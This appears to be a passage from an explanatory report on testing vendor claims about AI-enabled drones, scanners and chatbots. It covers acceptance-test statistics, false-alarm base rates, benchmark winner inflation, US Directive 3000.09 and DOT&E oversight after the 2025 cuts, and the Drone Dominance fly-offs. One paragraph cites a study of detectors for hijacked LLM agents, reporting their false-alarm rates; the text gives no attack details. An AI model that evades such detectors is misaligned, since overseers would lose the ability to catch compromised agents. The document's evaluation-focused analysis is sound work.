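STM, the manufacturer, had advertised onboard machine learning and both autonomous and manual modes. After the UN report, it denied that anyone had used the drone to attack targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The advertising, the panel's sentence about programming and the denial could all be true if the drone had an autonomous mode that its operators never used in an attack. STM also stood to gain from both the advertising and the denial, since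 autonomy attracts military buyers and a reputation for unsupervised killing may put off the governments that must approve exports.

The memory of a Kargu-2 recovered from the battlefield might settle the matter by showing which software the drone carried, which mode its crew had selected and whether an operator approved the final dive. A recording of its control signals during an attack would also help. Without such evidence, the Libyan case can't support a buyer's belief that the Kargu-2 finds its own targets or a critic's belief that it killed people that way.

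### Chinese drones "advertised as" autonomous

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, told a conference that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. The transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, contains no product name and no evidence that the advertising was true. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that he stressed the word "advertised".

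That qualification weakened as the remark was repeated. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) described it as the first acknowledgement by a senior US defence official that China was selling drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". A U.S. Indo-Pacific Command article on another Esper speech quoted him as saying that the makers were selling "autonomous drones they claim can conduct lethal, targeted strikes". In that wording, Esper attributed only the strike capability to the makers' claims and presented the drones' autonomy as fact. He also had an incentive to take Chinese advertising seriously, since he used the 2019 speech to press Congress for stable funding and to argue that America had to lead in military AI.

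Outsiders disagreed about the product. Defense One gave the Blowfish A3, a helicopter-like drone from the Chinese company Ziyan, as an example of such marketing. Other media pointed to the Blowfish A2, while FlightGlobal found it unclear which aircraft Esper meant. Kania thought he may have had a Ziyan system in mind, and she judged that public information was not enough to assess the maturity of China's autonomous weapons with high confidence.

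A customer with a Blowfish drone could learn more in an afternoon than those reports established. With the vendor's staff gone, the customer's crew could mark out a search area, jam the control link, move a truck, and see whether the drone found it. A foreign government without access to the drone would have to rely on the operating manual, the buyer's acceptance-test records, or a captured aircraft. The manual would be a good start, because it has to include the step, if any, at which the crew selects the target.

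## How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its drone can find a moved truck 90% of the time while its control link is jammed. One successful flight is weak evidence for that rate, because a drone that succeeds only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing the same trial. The buyer needs more flights, and the number depends on the success rate in question and on how much risk of accepting a false claim the buyer will tolerate.

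### Runs without a failure

In the simplest test, the buyer flies the drone n times and accepts it only if every flight succeeds. Suppose the test is meant to show a success rate of R, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. A drone with a true rate of R then passes with probability Rⁿ, and a worse drone is less likely to pass.

The buyer chooses a confidence level, C. At 90% confidence, a drone that falls short of R may pass no more than 10% of the time, which is 1 − C. The buyer therefore needs enough flights to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides of Rⁿ = 1 − C and dividing gives:

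n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the brochure's 90% at 90% confidence, that is −2.303 divided by −0.105, or 21.9, so the buyer needs 22 hits in a row. Jose (2023), who writes on quality engineering, calls this the success run theorem and gives the same figure. Showing 95% at 95% confidence takes 59 straight successes, and 99% at 95% confidence takes 299. High success rates take many trials to show because failures are rare, so a short run will probably contain none even if the product is slightly worse than advertised.

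One miss ends this test, which seems harsh. If the buyer allows one miss, the chance that a drone with rate R passes is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one:

Rⁿ + n × (1 − R) × Rⁿ⁻¹

With R at 90%, this first falls below 10% at 38 flights, so tolerating a single miss costs 16 more drones.

The percentages for reliability and confidence are easy to swap. In the summary of *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory manual on this kind of test, Collins (2010) says that 29 trials without a failure show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Later in the manual, he calculates that they show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The claim in the summary would need 45 trials without a failure.

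The 90% confidence level limits how often a bad drone passes the test. It is not the chance that a drone that passed is good, which also depends on how many of the drones vendors submit are bad. Suppose every drone on the market hits its target 85% of the time. Each would have about a 3% chance of passing the 22-flight test, and every drone that passed would still be worse than advertised.

### The buyer's risk and the seller's risk

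The buyer's risk is the chance that a product below the required standard passes the test, and the seller's risk is the chance that a product that meets the standard fails it. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) calls these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

The 22-flight test favors the buyer over the seller. A drone that hits exactly 90% of the time, as advertised, fails it nine times out of ten. To have a 90% chance of passing, a drone would need a true hit rate of about 99.5%.

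Other tests make it easier for weaker products to pass. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), gives the example of a 20-item test that a product passes with 16 or more successes. A product that succeeds 90% of the time will nearly always pass, but one that succeeds 80% of the time will also pass more often than not. The table gives the chance of passing each test.

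| True success rate | 22 hits in 22 flights | At least 37 in 38 | At least 16 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 63% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 96% |
| 95% | 32% | 43% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 80% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Only more trials can reduce both risks at once. A buyer who wants a nine-in-ten chance of rejecting a drone that succeeds 90% of the time, and the same chance of accepting one that succeeds 95% of the time, needs about 180 test flights. Few buyers will destroy that many drones to detect a five-point difference, but a city testing a chatbot can easily ask it 180 questions.

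The contract clause suggested earlier requires the city's chatbot to answer at least 90% of 300 permit questions correctly. The seller's risk is high, because a chatbot with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would fail nearly half the time, while one at 88% would pass about one time in six. A careful vendor would therefore want a true accuracy of about 93% before signing. The clause still serves its main purpose, because a chatbot that is right 66% of the time has practically no chance of passing.

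### What range of true rates fits the result

A pass or fail result discards information, and vendors often publish a figure with no pass mark. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Collins derives. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the true rate at which a result this good or better would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5% of the time. If testers calculated such intervals for many products, at least 95% would contain the product's true rate.

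All four of these results are "90%":

| Result | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 450 of 500 | 87.0% to 92.5% |

The second row matches the imaginary brochure's 45 hits in 50 attacks. Even if the buyer accepts attacks as the denominator, the drone's true hit rate could plausibly be below 80%. Using all 100 launches gives an interval of about 35% to 55%, which excludes 90%. More flights would narrow either interval but would not correct the denominator.

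Exact intervals matter most for small tests. The usual shortcut takes the observed success rate and adds and subtracts a margin based on a bell curve. For 20 successes in 20 trials, that margin is zero, which implies certainty that the product never fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the exact lower limit as 83.2%. *AnyRank* (2026) finds that robotics researchers typically use such large-sample approximations even with too few trials for them to be reliable.

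### Stopping early

Fixed-size tests waste trials once the answer is obvious. In the Second World War, US Navy Captain Garret Schuyler complained about a test of two projectile designs that might need 1,000 paired firings. An experienced ordnance officer could often tell after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

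In Wald's test, the tester compares two possible success rates by updating a score after every trial. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether a drone hits 90% of the time, as advertised, or only 70%. The score starts at 1 and equals the probability of the results so far if the hit rate is 70%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. Each miss multiplies the score by 3, because the chance of a miss is 30% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one. Each hit multiplies it by 7/9.

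The buyer also needs two stopping limits. Let α be the seller's risk, the chance of rejecting a 90% drone, and β the buyer's risk, the chance of accepting a 70% drone. Wald's approximate limits are:

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

With both risks at 10%, A is 9 and B is 1/9. The buyer rejects the drone when the score reaches 9, accepts it when the score falls to 1/9, and otherwise flies again. Two misses at the start bring the score to 9, so the buyer can reject the drone after two flights. Nine hits at the start bring the score below 1/9, so the buyer accepts it. With one miss, the drone needs 14 hits to be accepted.

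A fixed-size test with the same two risks takes 25 flights, with 21 hits to pass. The sequential version takes on average about 17 flights for a 90% drone and 14 for a 70% drone. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. A drone between those rates, such as an 80% drone, can fly many times before the test reaches a decision, so the buyer should also set a maximum number of flights.

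Nine straight hits in an acceptance test are stronger evidence for a drone hit rate of 90% than for one of 70%. But by the zero-failure formula, they show with 90% confidence only that the rate is at least about 77%, which is less than the brochure claims.

The buyer has to write down the stopping rule before the first flight. Stopping whenever the results look good makes the error rate much higher, as does adding flights to a fixed-size test that has just failed. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn against the second practice in robotics, where researchers usually have time for only 10 to 60 trials in each setting. They built a sequential test for comparing two robot-control programs that needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. If the planned trials run out without enough evidence, the result is inconclusive,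 which is often correct for two similar products.

### Why a detector needs a second number

A success rate alone can describe a drone sent to hit a truck, but a detector also has to handle everything that isn't a threat. A weapons scanner that sounded an alarm for every passenger would detect 100% of weapons, so the buyer also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm.

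The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are real threats. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

A scanner with 95% detection and 2% false alarms would give mostly false alarms in a place where one person in 10,000 carries a weapon. Among a million people, it would catch 95 of the 100 who are armed but also flag 19,998 of the 999,900 who are not, so fewer than 0.5% of its alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to an AI-text detector in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. If 1% of essays are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct, and if half are AI-written, 95% are correct.

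Whether a buyer can accept mostly false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. Searching 2% of passengers may be tolerable. But if an attack drone's targeting software had the same figures and the drone struck everything the software flagged, it would hit about 210 harmless objects for each real target. A 95% detection rate in a drone brochure is close to meaningless without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how many harmless objects, such as farm vehicles, are in the area.

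New York's police tested Evolv's AI weapons scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024. They made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, which found no guns and produced 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans also found 12 knives, and the police would not say whether these were illegal (Stars and Stripes, 2024). Even if all 12 were illegal, about nine in ten alarms were false.

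The pilot measured the false-alarm rate fairly well, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 5.1%, but it gave almost no information about how well the scanner detects guns. The scanner found none, which could mean that nobody carried a gun or that it missed the guns people carried. To measure detection, the police would have had to send known guns through. By the zero-failure formula, detecting all of 59 planted guns would show a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

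The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the detector is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for attacks on AI agents. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those chosen to resemble attacks. When 2% of sessions were attacks and the rest were a mixture of harmless sessions, it gave about 12 false alerts for each true one. A vendor can lower its false-alarm rate by testing on easy material, so the buyer has to ask what the harmless cases were. For the drone, a car park full of delivery vans is a harder test than an empty field.

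Both numbers must also come from the same threshold setting. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and adjusting it to miss fewer threats causes more false alarms. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the zero-failure formula to shop software that estimates customers' ages. They set the threshold just high enough to flag every minor in the test and count how many adults get through without a check. In a simulation with 60 minors, the software had to flag anyone who looked younger than 23.4, and 18% of adults aged 18 to 50 needed a manual check. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is. A stricter buyer would have the vendor fix the threshold before the test.

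### The best of several attempts

These calculations all assume that the buyer sees every attempt. A drone that hits 85% of the time has about a 3% chance of hitting 22 times in a row. A vendor that restarts the test after each miss has about an even chance of at least one perfect run in 25 tries at the test, and can then truthfully report 22 straight hits. *Where Does the Success-Testing Formula Come From?* (Schenkelberg, 2015) uses a supplier's run of 22 successes as its example of a result that a buyer has to interpret. Before interpreting such a result, the buyer should ask how many other runs there were.

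The best of several test scores tends to be too high, even when nobody cheats. On a test of n questions, the score of a model with a true score of p varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true score of 50% on 500 questions, that is 2.24 percentage points. If ten equally good models are tested and their chance errors are independent, the best score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.4 points, above the true score. The ten models could come from ten vendors, or from one vendor that trained ten versions and published the best result.

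*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on public AI benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, 173 entries competed and two tied for first place at 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points. A figure well below 3.4 is expected because scores near 80% vary less than scores near 50%, the entries weren't equally good, and models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so chance tends to move their scores together. The inflation was still larger than the median gain by which new entries took the lead in 2025, which was 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

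A buyer who picks the top scorer from ten honest bids will see the same inflation. The buyer can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Xu and colleagues used this split to check their correction. Before correction, the winners' scores fell by an average of 2.38 points on the fresh half. The correction reduced the error to 0.73.

### When the arithmetic stops applying

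The formulas treat each trial as an independent draw from the conditions in which the buyer will use the product, but real trials often share a crew, a field or an afternoon's weather. If m flights take place on each day and r is the correlation between results on the same day, n flights give only as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With ten flights on each of five days and a correlation of 0.3, 50 flights give about as much information as 14 independent ones. The buyer would learn more from two flights on each of 25 days, but moving a test crew 25 times may cost more than buying the drones.

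Repeating test questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking a chatbot the same 100 permit questions three times improves the estimate of its accuracy on those 100. But residents will ask other questions, and testing with 300 different questions would give much more information about the chatbot's accuracy on those.

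The number of trials grows with the number of conditions the claim covers. Twenty-two hits in daylight over farmland show nothing about woods at night. If the buyer wants to confirm a 90% hit rate at 90% confidence by day and by night, with and without jamming, in fields and among trees, that makes eight combinations at 22 flights each, or 176 flights. Statistical models that share information between combinations can reduce the number of flights, and NIST recommends one family of them, but they add assumptions about how the conditions relate. A buyer with 40 drones will probably do better to test the two or three conditions that matter most and treat performance in the others as unknown.

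An enemy makes this worse because it doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose the drone fails whenever a truck has a striped tarpaulin over it. Almost no truck in the test has one, so the drone can pass 299 flights in a row, and its true success rate under test conditions may well be above 99%. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and hands out striped tarpaulins, the rate falls towards zero. No sample size guards against that. The buyer needs people who try to defeat the drone. Their results measure how hard they had to work to find a failure, which a confidence interval doesn't measure.

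Finally, the product has to stay the same during the test. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot's software issues commands, or how much of the past it uses, changes the system under evaluation. If the vendor installs an update after the twelfth of 22 straight successes, the buyer has 12 successes for the old version and 10 for the new one. The new version is the one on sale, and 10 straight successes support a success rate of only about 79% at 90% confidence.

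## Formal military testing of AI-enabled systems

Armed forces can test a drone far more thoroughly than a city can test a chatbot, because they have ranges, jammers, trucks and soldiers who can fly it in the rain. In the United States, a weapon that goes through the full process starts with a written requirement, then undergoes developmental and operational testing, followed by a report to Congress, before the Pentagon buys it in large numbers. Each stage would test a different part of a vendor's claim that its drone "finds and strikes vehicles autonomously".

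### The requirement

The service that wants a weapon, such as the Army, writes requirements for what the weapon must do and how well. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government testers to get involved at this stage, because they may have no practical way to test a requirement that is testable in principle.

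Suppose the Army drafts a requirement that the drone may attack a civilian vehicle on no more than one flight in 1,000. Showing this at 90% confidence would take about 2,300 flights past civilian vehicles with no attack on any of them, by the zero-failure formula. A tester who sees the draft can point this out while the Army can still choose to run most of the cases in simulation, accept a looser standard, or restrict the drone to areas without civilian traffic.

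### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic developmental and operational testing of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whichever purchasing route they take. It also sets up a senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

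Whether the drone needs this review depends on who selects its targets. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting a general type of target, such as any tank of a given model, doesn't qualify. A drone is exempt if its pilot picks out a truck, but it needs the review if the crew only marks out a square kilometre and the drone chooses a truck there. The directive also exempts some weapons that a person supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship.

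Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that these definitions leave open. A commander sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive 20 minutes after the sighting. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander selected those targets. The article adds that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because military policy restricts how troops use them.

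A vendor has a reason to stress autonomy in its brochure and operator control to reviewers, as it might when applying for an export licence. A drone advertised as "compliant with 3000.09" may have an operator who picks the targets, in which case it did not need a senior review.

When a drone does need the review, the officials first check the design and the test plans. The drone must keep each attack within the time and area that its operators intended, and break off or ask an operator if it can't. Before the drone is fielded, the officials must verify that it was tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need.

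Outsiders can rarely tell whether a review took place. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that no weapon had needed the review as of 2019.

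In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the January 2023 directive and told it to review the text every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about any revision that compresses testing. His concern is reasonable because the memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and faster adoption, but only the wording of the update can show whether it is justified. A buyer should ask any vendor that cites the directive which version it means.

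### What developmental testers measure

The programme office runs developmental testing, often with the contractor. For AI, the guidebook covers testing of datasets, the models trained on them, and the complete systems.

A tester might begin with the pictures used to train the drone's vision model. If nearly all of them show clean trucks in summer, the model may miss a muddy truck in January, and testing it on more summer pictures won't reveal the problem.

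The tester would then run the model on held-out pictures and count its mistakes by type in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose the test set has 500 military trucks and 500 buses, and the model labels 470 of the trucks and 40 of the buses as military trucks. It has found 94% of the trucks, with a false-alarm rate of 8% on buses.

Recognition is one step in an attack. If the drone reaches the search area on 95% of launches, recognises the truck 94% of the time and hits what it dives at 90% of the time, it will succeed on about 80% of launches. This assumes that a problem at one step doesn't make problems at the next more likely, which may be wrong. A jammer could push the drone off course, so it approaches the truck from an angle missing from the training pictures. The testers therefore also have to fly the whole system.

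Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software always obeys a stated rule. For a few properties, they can provide stronger evidence than test flights, and the guidebook recommends them as a complement to physical tests. An engineer might prove that the drone's code never permits a dive at a point outside the area the crew marked. The proof would cover every possible flight, which no number of trials can do. But it would hold only if the drone's position reading is correct, which it may not be under jamming, and it would not show that the object inside the area is a truck.

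### What changes when the software learns

The guidebook's special testing methods are for machine learning. It treats AI that follows rules written by people, such as an older expert system, as "just software." Ordinary software tests are enough for such systems, including some that vendors call "AI-powered."

A tester can infer less from each test of a trained model than from a test of hand-written rules. A programmer might write a rule that the drone dives only at objects longer than five metres. A tester can read the rule, try objects of 4.9 and 5.1 metres, and be fairly confident about the rest. A trained vision model has no such written rule, and it can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It may recognise a truck from the front and the side but miss it from an angle in between. The guidebook lists this sensitivity to small changes in the input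 as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

The June memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, including conditions outside those intended. A drone that hits 90% of trucks over summer farmland is reliable there. Its robustness depends on how well it performs over snow, and on whether it fails there by aborting the attack or by attacking a tractor. Testers can't anticipate every condition, so they have to pick some harsh ones and record how the drone fails as well as how often.

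Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly retrain a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct bad behaviour. But a change that takes the weapon beyond what the senior officials approved, such as a substantially different algorithm or set of targets, needs a new senior review. Smaller changes made after the first full operational test require retesting to check that they have not degraded critical safety features.

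The retesting rule covers safety features, not performance. An update that lowered the drone's hit rate from 90% to 75% could satisfy it if the drone still stayed inside its area and responded to the abort button. A buyer who cares about the hit rate has to include it in the test plan for every release.

The directive's definition of failure is more useful to the buyer. It includes cases where a weapon doesn't perform as intended because of human error, jamming, decoys or other enemy action. A drone's misses therefore count as failures even if its maker blames them on the crew or enemy jamming.

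### What operational testers add

Each service's operational testers belong to an organisation that doesn't manage the programme, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. They give the drone to ordinary soldiers and judge it by four criteria that appear throughout US test reports.

| Term | Question about the drone | How it could fail despite an accurate vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Can a unit use it to stop enemy vehicles? | The crew needs ten minutes to launch it, and the trucks have gone |
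| Suitable | Can ordinary soldiers operate it and keep it working? | Cold drains the batteries, or the crew starts ignoring a screen full of false alarms |
| Survivable | Does it last long enough under enemy action? | Defenders shoot it down on the way |
| Lethal | Does a hit destroy the target? | It hits the truck, which drives on |

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon office of the same name, oversees this work. DOT&E approves the operational test plans for major programmes and for others on its oversight list. US law generally bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon, unless the military plans to have them support it in combat too. Under that rule, the maker's best pilot would not be allowed to fly the drone in its operational test.

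The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for large and sustained investment in test facilities so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI and other new technology. It refers to "capability gaps that prevent adequate weapon performance validation". With such gaps, a drone may pass a jamming test because the range has only old jammers. The June memorandum ordered a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

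The report also warns that extensive use of AI makes it more important to measure a system's usability and the workload, fatigue and frustration it causes. Surveys are often the only way to do this. For the drone, a survey could reveal that soldiers approve every target the software proposes because they have no time to check. The flight logs alone would show a person approving each strike, so the test team could wrongly conclude that the soldiers were exercising judgement.

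Live tests can't cover every kind of battle, so the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also relies on simulation. To check a simulation, testers can fly a drone 30 times, simulate the same 30 flights, and compare the results. A close match supports using the simulation only for conditions similar to those of the real flights. A vision model may respond quite differently to simulated snow than to real snow, even if the simulated snow looks convincing to a person. Under US law, simulation alone cannot serve as the operational test of a major weapon.

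DOT&E now wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This fits the National Academies' criticism that separate phases don't suit AI. It could also save money, because a fault that soldiers find early costs less to fix. DOT&E also plans to use the contractor's test data to judge how well a weapon performs in operation, which is risky because the contractor chose the test conditions and gains from a good result. A sensible division would be to use the contractor's data to find faults and design trials, but to base the final hit rate on flights that government testers planned and recorded.

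The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems dates from December 2024. DOT&E has promised to overhaul testing policy and manuals, and the June memorandum set an early October 2026 deadline for submitting standard methods for testing national security AI. The Pentagon will publish those methods only "where appropriate", so vendors and allied buyers may not see them all. The developmental guidebook is also a first release and leaves fuller treatment of generative AI for later editions.

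### Whether a bad report can stop a purchase

Under US law, a major weapons programme can't move beyond low-rate initial production (building limited numbers) until it has finished operational testing and DOT&E has reported to the defence secretary and Congress. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

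The law doesn't require the report to be favourable and DOT&E has no veto, so the Pentagon may put a weapon that tested badly into full production. A bad result gives the defence secretary or Congress a reason to act. Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985 after poor tests. But the Navy kept buying its Littoral Combat Ships for years after DOT&E reported that they were not expected to survive intense combat.

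This law would probably not apply to the brochure's drone, because small drones seldom cost enough to count as major programmes. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing, but the service buying the drone could judge the results itself unless DOT&E added the drone to its list. "Tested by the US military" can therefore describe anything from a multi-year trial with a report to Congress to a service's own test that nobody outside the service has reviewed.

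Outsiders have also lost access to published results. All of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter in which members of both armed services committees asked the Pentagon to restore them. A foreign ministry considering an American weapon could previously look it up in those reports for free.

### The testing office after the 2025 cuts

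In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30 and drop work that the law didn't require. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

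Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) draws on staffing data, documents and interviews with officials. The U.S. Senate letter, citing the audit, says the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but it also reports 90 removals, which fits a fall from 265.) The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the removed programmes, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

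Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about two to nearly six. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because the office also has military staff and some programmes need far more attention than others. Staff who assess programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had some in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise, and a reviewer needs to know that field to judge a claim that a system "works under jamming".

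The order also ended DOT&E's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told GAO that they had no access to the central data for about two months. GAO suggests that the Pentagon consider a repository of its own.

The office's staff also warned that troops could now receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The lawmakers present this as GAO's own finding, but the passage Breaking Defense quotes attributes it to the staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. The loss of people and expertise is well documented. It is much harder to establish whether that loss has already allowed a flawed weapon to reach troops, partly because fewer people are checking for flaws.

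The Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, may matter more for AI. It lets a service develop or field a weapon quickly by skipping parts of the normal process. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on DOT&E's list, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for more oversight of them. Most fast-track weapons therefore reach troops without DOT&E's independent review. The U.S. Senate letter quotes GAO as reporting concerns that the services might be using the route to avoid operational testing. The low number alone doesn't prove evasion, and a service can have good reasons for speed, especially when drones become obsolete within months. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require some oversight of fast-track efforts.

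The cuts also make it harder to follow the guidebook's advice to involve testers early, because an office with 30 civilian positions can't send many people to meetings about weapons that haven't been built yet. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its main purchasing routes largely omitted early tester involvement, and the lawmakers wrote in August that the department had not yet acted on any of the 13 recommendations.

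### The British approach

JSP 936, a November 2024 document on dependable AI in defence, sets out the British Ministry of Defence's main rules. They cover AI throughout the ministry, including office software, whereas the American senior review covers only certain weapons. The British rules make senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the organisation and require more senior approval as the risk rises. Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E with a legal duty to report test results to the legislature, so outsiders have less evidence than in the United States about how well the systems work.

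JSP 936 applies to software that recommends targets to a commander, but Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that aren't weapons. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. A tester would then have to examine the software that proposed the target together with the drone that hit it.

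## Competitive trials and combat records

In a fly-off, rival products attempt the same tasks in front of the buyer, who then orders from the best performers. The buyer chooses the tasks and sees the failures, which seldom happens in a vendor's own demonstration. A fly-off also takes only weeks, while the operational testing that US law requires for major weapons can take years.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program plans to spend $1.1 billion on small attack drones through four fly-offs, called Gauntlets. Most entrants are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. The Pentagon sets prices and quantities in advance, and higher-ranked vendors get larger orders.

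### How the Gauntlets work

Gauntlet 1 began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with about 25 companies. Troops flew the drones after two hours of training, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Evaluators scored strike accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target, and the pilots rated each drone. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said the pilots' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. The British company Skycutter won with 99.3 points out of 100, about 12 more than the American company Neros.

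S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets out the rules for Gauntlet 2. Vendors' own pilots flew a qualifying round in June, and vendors that passed had to deliver 120 drones on time for a fixed price. Troops then flew these drones at Fort Carson, Colorado, in scenarios that the vendors had not seen in full. Vendors could enter a long-distance mission, a close-quarters mission or both.

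| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' training | Two hours | Three or four days |
| Tasks | Hit a stationary target up to 10 km away; search and strike in a town setting | Find and strike targets 5 to 20 km away, or in and around buildings |
| Jamming | None | Planned throughout |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858, by 23 platforms from 19 companies |
| Distance | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 platforms evaluated at long distance reached 15 km |
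| Order for first place | Up to 2,500 drones | 8,000 drones in each mission |

Neros placed first at close quarters and third at long distance in Gauntlet 2. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros. This matches the number the published schedule allots for those two places.

### What a place on the leaderboard proves

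The distance figures that Harper (2026) quotes from officials in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* measure different things, although they suggest a huge improvement in six months. The first is a share of drones. The second is a count of platforms that reached 15 km, 11 in all, and it would include a model that got there on only one flight in four.

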